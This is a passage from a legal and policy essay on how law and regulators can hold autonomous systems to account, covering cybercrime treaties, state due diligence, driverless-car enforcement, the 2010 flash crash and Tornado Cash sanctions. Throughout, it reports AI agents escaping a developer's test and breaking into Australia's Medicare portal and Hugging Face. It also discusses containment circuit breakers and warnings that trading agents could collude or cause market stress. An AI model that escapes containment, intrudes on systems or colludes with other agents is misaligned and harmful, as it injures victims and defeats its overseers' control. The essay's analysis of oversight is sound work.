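This ratio alone proves little, since the law against burglary works even though a trial takes months and the crime takes minutes. Delay does harm when evidence disappears, when the offender carries on, or when there are too many requests to handle. Agents make all of these more likely. A developer may delete the logs of routine runs, an uncontained agent can reach its next victim the same night, and a single faulty test can leave victims in a dozen countries, each of which would have to send its own request.

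Governments have created faster ways to get evidence from other countries. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on cybercrime, has about 80 members, including Australia and the United States. Members must make hacking a crime, keep a contact point open day and night, and have data preserved for at least 60 days at another member's request while the slower paperwork proceeds. European Union rules that took effect in August 2026 go further, letting a prosecutor in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

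An agreement between Australia and the United States, in force since 2024, lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American technology companies. It would not have helped here, because it covers only offences that carry at least three years in prison, and Australia's basic access offence carries two. American law also forbids Australia to use it to target Americans or American companies. Australian authorities can use the agreement to read a suspect's messages on an American service, but not to investigate the company that runs the service.

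Another gap in the Budapest Convention concerns company liability. Members must hold a company liable when poor supervision lets someone under its authority commit an offence for its benefit. The complaint against OpenAI is close to this, but the rule applies only if the offender is a natural person, which an agent is not.

A newer treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, grew out of a Russian proposal. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it drew 72 signatories, including China and Russia, when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and was far short of that at the start of 2026. It would extend the sharing of electronic evidence to any crime that carries four years or more in prison, and human rights groups object that this would help repressive governments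 pursue critics abroad. The convention changes little for agents, since its hacking offence also requires intent.

OpenAI offered Australian investigators a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email, and Kwon flew to Sydney, so they did not need any of these treaties to learn what had happened. The treaties matter when a company refuses to cooperate.

### Must the United States control its companies' agents?

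Australia could in principle pursue a claim against the company's government instead of the company. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The court said that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence.

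The duty can cover harm done by private companies. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to pay for damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had done to farms in Washington state. A claimant has to show that the government failed to control a danger it knew about, but not that the company acted for the government, which would be a question of attribution.

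Australia would lose a claim against the United States over the Medicare break-in. There is no sign that the US government knew about the break-in in June, when OpenAI itself apparently did not, and no American agency watches OpenAI's servers as Albania watched its coast. The harm was also too slight. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, limits a state's duty to stop operations from its territory to those with serious adverse consequences for the other state. Most of its experts also rejected a general duty to monitor networks in advance.

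A claim over a later and worse incident would be stronger, because the American government has known since the summer of 2026 that several American companies run agents capable of hacking and that some of these agents have escaped. A claimant could argue that a government that knows this must at least require secure test environments. That argument would extend *Corfu Channel*, which concerned a known minefield, to a known kind of accident. *Trail Smelter*, where the arbitrators prescribed controls on future emissions, gives it some support.

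Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them online. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say it does. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule for cyberspace, and the United States and Israel take a similar view. They point to a 2015 report by a United Nations expert group, which lists the principle among voluntary norms. Australia would find it awkward to rely on its own position, which is that a state aware of "an internationally wrongful act" coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it. Strictly speaking, only states commit such acts, so an accident at a private laboratory would fall outside that wording.

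*Corfu Channel* also limits what a victim state may do on its own. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Australian police who broke into a foreign server to find out whose agent had attacked the portal would risk the same objection.

### If the agent had come from a rival

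Australia learned of the break-in because a company in the United States, an allied country, searched its own records and wrote to the Australian government. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese laboratory that did not check its records or did not report what it found, Services Australia might still not know. If it did find traces of the intrusion, it would see someone running commands on a government server from a Chinese network, and the obvious conclusion would be espionage. A claim that the agent had only been researching medical spending would sound absurd, even if it were true.

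The legal routes would also be much worse. Australia and China have a treaty on mutual legal assistance, but Australia never ratified the extradition treaty they signed in 2007, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. China has not joined the Budapest Convention. Its Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval, so even a laboratory that wanted to cooperate might need Beijing's permission. If the United Nations convention takes effect and both countries ratify it, Australian police would gain another channel, but the convention allows a government to refuse a request it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security.

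Australia has dealt with an uncooperative country before. After criminals stole the records of 9.7 million customers of Medibank, a private health insurer, in 2022, the government identified a Russian, Aleksandr Ermakov, as one of those responsible. It could not arrest him in Russia, so in January 2024 it imposed sanctions that made it a crime to provide him with assets. Australia did not need Russia's help to enforce them against people and banks under its jurisdiction. The sanctions probably inconvenienced him, but they did not bring him to trial.

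The planned regulator would have the same limits. Its penalties should worry OpenAI, which wants Australian customers and goodwill. They would do little to deter a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in Australia, even if the government raised the fines.

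## Driverless cars and traffic police

Traffic police deal with machines that are physically in front of them, so their job should be easier than that of Australia's planned regulator. Early on 27 September 2025, officers in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, were checking for drunk drivers when a driverless taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car, which belonged to Alphabet's taxi company Waymo, pulled over and connected the officers to a Waymo employee, KTNV reported. The police department said it didn't write a ticket because its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Carrier Management, 2025).

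The rules on the offence, the licence and the penalty all assumed a human driver, and the car had none. According to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025), state law required police to issue moving violations to a driver or operator. The driver normally signs the ticket as a promise to appear in court. A conviction brings a fine and a point on the driver's licence, and four points within a year can lead to suspension. Attribution and intent were not obstacles, because the officers had seen the offence and could read the number plate, and a driver who makes an illegal turn by mistake still gets a ticket.

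A lawyer might have argued that the company was the car's operator. California already defined the operator of an empty autonomous car as the person who caused the technology to engage, and its Vehicle Code counts a company as a person. But a patrol officer had no form or procedure for ticketing a company for a U-turn. Parking officers could ticket the cars because a parking ticket goes to the registered owner.

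### California's notice of noncompliance

In 2024, a year before the San Bruno stop, California passed AB 1777 to fix this problem. The law lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which for a Waymo taxi means Waymo. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, police could not use this power until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations. The DMV did so in April 2026, and police could issue notices from 1 July.

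Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the officer confirms that the car was driving itself and records the alleged violation, time, place and number plate in a notice. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV. The DMV can then demand video, speed data and the software's braking and steering commands.

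A notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance carries no fixed penalty, whereas a human driver faces a fine and eventual license suspension, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. The notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. Failing to report the notice to the DMV is riskier, because a company that misses the deadline can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). However, the DMV relies on the company to pass on the notice after a traffic stop, and the Assembly paper points out that police have no clear way to check whether it has done so.

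The emergency rules are stricter, and a power failure in San Francisco showed why they are needed. When traffic signals went out on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. In this respect, a fleet is easier to control than human drivers, whom police cannot clear from a street with a single message.

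IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that from 2028 another law, SB 1246, will allow fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

### Arizona and the United Kingdom

Arizona lets police cite the company directly. Under a 2018 governor's order and then a 2021 statute, a company that wants to run driverless cars must acknowledge in writing that it may be cited if a car breaks traffic law. Police practice changed more slowly than the law. In June 2024 a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had driven into an oncoming lane, and the dispatch record gave the result as "unable to issue citation to computer".

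Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Someone who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors cannot charge that person if the car speeds or runs a red light. This immunity ends once the car has signalled the person to take over and allowed enough time to do so. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and keep the car insured. If a taxi has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

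Regulators will be able to fine the company, order changes or withdraw its authorisation. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how willing regulators will be to use these powers.

If a legislature extended the immunity to software agents, Ruth, the customer whose browser's agent hired a second agent without telling her, would no longer be the easiest person for the map dealer to sue. The dealer would have to pursue a company instead, as a British prosecutor will have to when a driverless car runs a red light.

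### Cruise loses its permit

The most severe enforcement so far was against Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had meant to play the full video but had internet trouble, and that they did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also omitted the dragging.

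| Penalty on Cruise, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports | $1,500,000 |
| Criminal fine for a false report to NHTSA | $500,000 |
| Penalty from California's utilities commission | $112,500 |
| Total | $2,112,500 |

General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, about 5,000 times the total. Losing the permit did far more damage. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had decided to stop funding Cruise's taxi service.

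Prosecutors could bring a criminal case because people had written the report. They didn't have to ask whether the car had meant to do anything, the question that makes a prosecution over the Hugging Face break-in so difficult. An AI company that lied to investigators about an escaped agent could face the same kind of charge under existing law.

### Waymo on the freeways

Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. Under the new regulations, the DMV can order a company to shrink its fleet, stay off certain roads, limit its hours, or keep a person in the car. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

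The DMV soon needed these powers. In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active freeway construction zones, and the company paused its freeway trips. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the fault (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In early November, after freeway trips had resumed, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

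On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. A DMV spokesperson cited the November incidents, earlier restrictions and earlier corrective measures, but not a count of police notices. The permit was evidently a stronger control than the new form.

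Waymo responded by stopping freeway trips everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If those figures are even roughly right, taking all of Waymo's cars off the road would push many passengers into more dangerous ones. The DMV's narrower restriction, which let trips on ordinary streets continue, would avoid most of that harm.

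### Fines, points and software fixes

A fine that would annoy a human driver is trivial to a company of Waymo's size. Waymo's cars collected about 8,300 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines came to $957,008, or roughly $50 a month for each car in its Bay Area fleet. They don't seem to have had much effect. The weekly number of tickets rose by about 80% between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the fleet grew by about half in a year, though more pick-ups per car might explain some of the difference. In November, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described a Waymo driving around the city with a parking ticket still on its windshield.

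Points on a licence can deter even rich drivers, because they can lose the right to drive and cannot pay to have the points removed. But the system is hard to apply to a fleet that shares one driver. If the usual limit of four points in a year applied to Waymo's software as a whole, the company might lose its licence within days. The limit could instead rise with mileage. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, about what 4,700 average American drivers cover in a year. At four points per driver, it could commit nearly 19,000 violations over that period before losing its licence. Neither version seems sensible, and a regulator doesn't need either if it can restrict the company's permit according to the danger its cars pose.

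Defenders of company liability reply that punishment matters less when the offender can be reprogrammed. Teaching a human driver not to make an illegal U-turn corrects only that driver, whereas one software fix can correct every car in the fleet. The San Bruno officers hoped for such a fix when they reported the turn to Waymo as a "glitch". Fortune (2025) describes a larger example from that December, when Waymo recalled its software after Texas officials had documented at least 19 cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

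The reply is right about how far a correction can spread, but that helps only if the correction works. Waymo's June recall was supposed to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones, but in November three of them entered the same zone. Cars that share software share its faults, including any that a failed fix leaves behind. Waymo also needs a reason to put engineers on a problem before somebody dies. Parking fines may be too small to provide one, but the freeway order gives it a commercial reason, because it loses freeway trips until it can show that the cars have improved.

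### Could the same methods control software agents?

California could adapt because its regulators had four advantages, and they have few of them over software agents.

| Advantage | Driverless taxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| A visible body | Police can stop it and read its plate | A victim may see only a login or a network address |
| A permit | The DMV can restrict or withdraw it | A developer needs no general licence to release an agent |
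| Few operators | Six companies may test without a driver in California | Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model |
| Full logs | The DMV can demand video and driving data | Records may be incomplete, deleted or split between companies |

A driverless car's physical location also determines which jurisdiction it falls under. A taxi has to be in California to break California's traffic law, and police can tow it away. When OpenAI's agent reached Australia's Medicare portal, Australian police had nothing to seize.

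The table overstates the lack of permits. Banks, airlines and hospitals already need official permission to operate, and their regulators could restrict that permission if an agent caused harm. This would give regulators some control over deployers in those industries even if developers remained unlicensed, but not over a private person who runs an agent at home.

There are also far fewer developers of the most capable models than users of agents. A government could inspect these few laboratories much as the DMV oversees a few taxi companies. The 2026 break-ins came from laboratories of this kind. Inspection is less effective once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer can no longer correct every copy with an update.

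Of the advantages driverless cars offer police, logs are the one software agents could most easily match. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching records of past runs, so detailed records can exist even when nobody is watching at the time. California requires an autonomous car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. Lawmakers could set a similar rule for agents, though 30 seconds would be far too short for a break-in that lasts for days. Outsiders would also need the power to inspect the logs, because regulators received an incomplete account from Cruise even though the company had the data.

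Withdrawing permission would be the hardest part to copy for software agents. Cruise could not have kept hundreds of taxis running in San Francisco unnoticed, but somebody who lost permission to run an agent could restart it on a rented server in another country. A registration scheme would also have to deal with operators who never register.

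## The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, briefly wiping out around $1 trillion of market value. It was over before any official could order anything, whereas California's DMV had days to decide whether to keep Waymo off the freeways. Much of the trading was done by automated programs, which followed fixed rules written by people and were far simpler than today's AI agents.

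The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they released preliminary findings after 12 days and their full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

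The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Prices were already falling that day because of bad economic news from Europe. The mutual fund company Waddell & Reed wanted to protect its investments against a further fall, so it started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion.

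The company set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size, which relied partly on human traders, had taken more than five hours.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the Accenture prices in this table. The rest comes from the regulators' report.

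| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The CME's computer pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-Mini soon starts to rise |
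| 2:46–2:50 | Accenture shares fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most shares are close to their earlier prices |

About two billion shares changed hands in 20 minutes, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), a paper from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. More than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60% away from that price, so an investor who had sold at 55% below it had to accept the loss. In total, they cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*.

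### How the programs affected each other

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions for long. At first they bought many of the fund's contracts. When their holdings reached a few thousand contracts, their programs began to sell, mostly to other high-frequency traders, which soon sold them too. The same contracts passed repeatedly among these firms, and each trade added to the day's volume.

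The fund's program based its sales on the previous minute's trading volume. In an invented example, if 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them. The rule relied on volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. That is usually reasonable, but that afternoon volume rose while buyers were disappearing.

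Similar rules then led buyers to withdraw from individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check for faulty data. Each firm was being careful, but together they left some shares with almost no genuine offers. Dealers had also posted "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent or $100,000, to meet a duty to quote a price, and never expected anyone to accept them. Orders to sell at any available price were matched with these quotes, so Accenture shares traded for a cent.

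### The dispute over the cause

The regulators mainly blamed the fund's sale in a market that was already nervous. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed up the regulators' report as finding "no one culprit".

The regulators found that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors who wanted to increase them bought. The fund's program alone sold about 35,000 in that time, enough to account for the whole gap. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, objected that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. These percentages are a weak defence of the sale, and less useful than the net figures, because so much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

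Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual E-Mini trades to examine whether high-frequency traders had made the crash worse. They found that these firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. That counts in the firms' favour, but it is less reassuring about the market's design, because programs trading as usual could not absorb an abnormal sale. An earlier draft concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but did add to its volatility.

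The pause may also deserve less credit than it usually gets. CME Group credits it with the recovery, and the timing fits. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were arriving increasingly late during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began labeling those trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

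### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in London. The American government accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and intending to cancel them (CFTC, 2015). His software placed several huge sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they frightened other traders but almost never went through.

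The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015), alleges that on 6 May these orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell. Sarao cancelled the last of them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall, though he kept placing other false orders until 2:45. He made about $879,000 that day.

Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. The complaint also contains evidence against a large role. The government's analysts looked at almost 400 days on which he traded and found that he used the technique on about 63% of them, or roughly 250 days, but only one of those days had a flash crash. He used it more heavily than usual on 6 May, so he may have weakened the market a little, but the fund's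 sale is a much better explanation for the crash.

The fall took four and a half minutes, and Sarao's arrest came nearly five years later. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. Fortune (2016) called it only the second conviction of a futures trader for criminal spoofing since Congress banned the practice in 2010. That ban came after the crash on 6 May, so prosecutors based the spoofing charge on a day in March 2014 and used older fraud and manipulation laws for the day of the crash.

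In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison, partly because he had helped the government catch others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). A probation officer had warned the judge that American authorities might be unable to enforce home detention in Britain.

Every order on the CME carried a code that identified the trader, so the exchange could tell which orders were Sarao's. It had been asking him about cancelled orders since March 2009, and one of its letters to him is dated the day of the crash. It still took five years to notice that his pattern of orders mattered, prove that he meant to deceive, and bring him to an American court, and he carried on trading in the meantime. According to the complaint, he made about $40 million trading E-Minis between 2010 and 2014, though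 not all of it necessarily came from spoofing. He forfeited nearly $13 million.

The proof of intent came largely from his emails. In 2009 he had asked for a software function that would cancel an order "if the market gets close". An AI agent that learned the same tactic by trial and error might leave no such request for investigators to find.

### Repairs that work at machine speed

The New York Stock Exchange's own method of slowing trading failed in the 2010 crash. According to CME Group, the exchange switched Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture to slower trading when their prices fell, but the prices kept falling because orders went to other exchanges. Accenture entered slower trading at 2:46:10 and was trading at one cent within about three minutes. The Chicago pause could stop every E-Mini order because they all went through the CME.

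A limit on fast programs therefore has to operate automatically, at a point that all of them pass through. For shares, regulators created the equivalent of such a point by making every exchange apply the same rules. The main repairs were these:

- **Price bands.** Since 2013, exchanges have had to reject trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the limit is usually 5%. A share averaging $40 can trade between $38 and $42, so a sale at one cent is impossible. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for five minutes.
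- **Market-wide halts.** These are circuit breakers, rules that halt activity automatically when a measured limit is crossed. The version in force in 2010 needed a 10% fall, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have stopped trading. Since 2013, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 has stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, as does one of 13%, unless it is nearly closing time. A fall of 20% ends the day.
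- **Checks by brokers.** Under a rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, a broker's systems must test each order before it reaches an exchange, and block it if it exceeds the customer's credit limit or looks like a mistake. The SEC banned stub quotes the same month.
- **The consolidated audit trail.** This is a single database of every order in American shares and options, from its placement through each change to its execution or cancellation. The SEC required it in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. It does not cover futures, so it would not have recorded Sarao's E-Mini orders.

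The first three can take effect during a crash, while the audit trail helps investigators afterwards. People still make the difficult decisions, but they do so before a crash, when they set the limits, or after it, when they decide which trades to cancel.

The broker checks soon failed at Knight Capital, a large trading firm. In August 2012 a faulty software update there sent millions of unintended orders to the exchanges. Knight needed about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. The rule required checks at the right point, but Knight had not built them properly, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

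### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the new price bands set off 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some of those pauses seem to have made matters worse. An exchange-traded fund owns a collection of shares and trades like a share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of what it owns by buying whichever is cheaper. With trading paused in many of the underlying shares, dealers could no longer calculate that value or protect themselves against losses, so they cut back their trading. One Vanguard fund fell 32% while its holdings fell about 9%. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

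The market-wide halt had its real test in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Trading stopped on four days that month, each time after a 7% fall, and the falls never reached the 13% limit. An industry study concluded that the halts had worked as intended, but they did not turn prices around. On 16 March trading halted almost as soon as it opened, and the S&P 500 still closed 12% down. Investors had good reasons to sell, so this was not a failure if the purpose of a halt is to give people time to think.

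China provides the clearest evidence that a halt can worsen a fall. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% drop and closed the market for the day after a 7% drop. Once the market hit the first limit, investors rushed to sell before the second one closed it, which economists call the magnet effect. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. The gap between the American limits of 7% and 13% is wider, which leaves prices more room to fall after the first halt.

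### AI agents in the markets

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has warned that trading agents could amplify volatility by reacting in unison and may need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank also thinks that relying on human oversight may no longer be realistic, according to Philippine Times' *AI agents could trigger market meltdown*. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026) reports that Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund is also concerned about herding.

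Some of the repairs made after the 2010 crash would work better than others if AI agents reacted in unison. Suppose 100,000 small investors use agents built on the same model, and all the agents decide to sell at once. A broker checking each order separately would see nothing wrong. Price bands and market-wide halts would still work, because they respond to the price whatever the reason for selling. Dempster, who works for the broker TradeStation, argues in *AI's Next Flash Crash?* (2026) that brokers should update their controls before a crash forces them to.

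Collusion would be harder to catch. Jonathan Hall, a member of the same committee, listed collusion among the dangers in November, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends. Agents could do this without crossing any price limit, and investigators might find no agreement between the agents' owners.

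### Agents on the open internet

Even so, an agent that trades shares has to go through a broker and an exchange. An agent that breaks into a server goes through no comparable intermediary. Its traffic crosses many networks, and no network operator can see what all agents are doing or has a duty to stop them. States whose military systems react to each other also have no intermediary like an exchange between them.

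A developer can still build a circuit breaker for the agents on its own computers. OpenAI's agents were on the public internet for three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that shut down the test as soon as any agent got out would have had plenty of time to take effect. It would also have taken the decision away from staff, who let the test continue despite earlier warnings. Cloud companies could apply similar rules to the machines they rent out. Neither rule would cover people who run downloaded models on their own hardware.

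Exchanges can also base a halt on a number they all measure the same way, such as a 7% fall, whereas an agent copying files may be doing its job or stealing them. A developer could set a simpler limit, such as halting an agent when it makes any connection from a sealed test to the outside, but few ordinary agents work in sealed environments. A limit strict enough to catch break-ins would probably interrupt much legitimate work. Mistaken halts are tolerable on an exchange partly because they last minutes and the exchange can cancel bad trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the copying of a password or a medical record.

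## Tornado Cash and software nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain. Its central programs have had no operator since 2020, so nobody can halt them the way the people who run a stock exchange can halt trading. In August 2022 the US government tried to stop people from using the service.

### How the mixer works

Ethereum is a public ledger kept by thousands of independent computers, and it has its own currency, ether. Payments move between numbered accounts called addresses, and every payment is public. Anyone who learns that an address belongs to a neighbour can see every payment the neighbour has made from it.

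A mixer breaks this trail. A user pays 100 ether into a pool of other people's 100-ether deposits and keeps a secret code. Later, the user proves cryptographically that they hold a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to, and the pool pays 100 ether to a new address. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that withdrawals are harder to trace when more people have deposited. If only one person has deposited, the withdrawal is obviously theirs, but if 1,000 people have, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing right.

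The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the ledger that run automatically when someone sends them a request. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) describes how the developers gave up control of them. At first the developers could still rewrite the pools. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they made at least twenty of the contracts permanently unchangeable. People who hold a token called TORN can vote on some optional features, but they can't vote to alter or close a pool.

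Some users had innocent reasons for wanting privacy. One plaintiff in *Van Loon* had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. But the Lazarus Group, a hacking team linked to North Korea, used it to launder stolen money.

### Sanctions on a program

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which bars Americans from dealing in the property of anyone listed. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts, including those that nobody could change. The Treasury said the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, which is close to the total that had ever passed through it. A Dutch court later put the laundered amount at $1.2 billion.

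Six users sued the Treasury. The sanctions rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A trial judge sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously reversed that decision.

Willett's opinion depends on the meaning of "property". In ordinary use, property is something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, and even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

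Treasury regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature", but Willett held that a person must be able to own these too. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes contracts with customers while its owner is elsewhere. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) summarises the appeals court's answer that the pools, unlike a vending machine, have no owner.

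The ruling seems to read the statute correctly, and it is narrow. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation could go on the sanctions list, or whether the Treasury could sanction the parts that people still control. Willett suggested that Congress might update the law. According to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*, the decision left prosecutors' powers over people and organisations largely untouched.

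The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 it took Tornado Cash off the list, citing "novel legal and policy issues", as Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports. It then argued that the lawsuit was over, but the plaintiffs wanted a judgment that would prevent a new listing. In April 2025 the trial court ruled the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that Roman Semenov, a Russian who had helped write the software, stayed on the list.

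### Prosecuting the developers

Dutch police arrested another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the sanctions began. He argued that he could not control what people did with the software. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges reasoned that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it, and that the makers had chosen not to build in safeguards against criminals. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 the court released him under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

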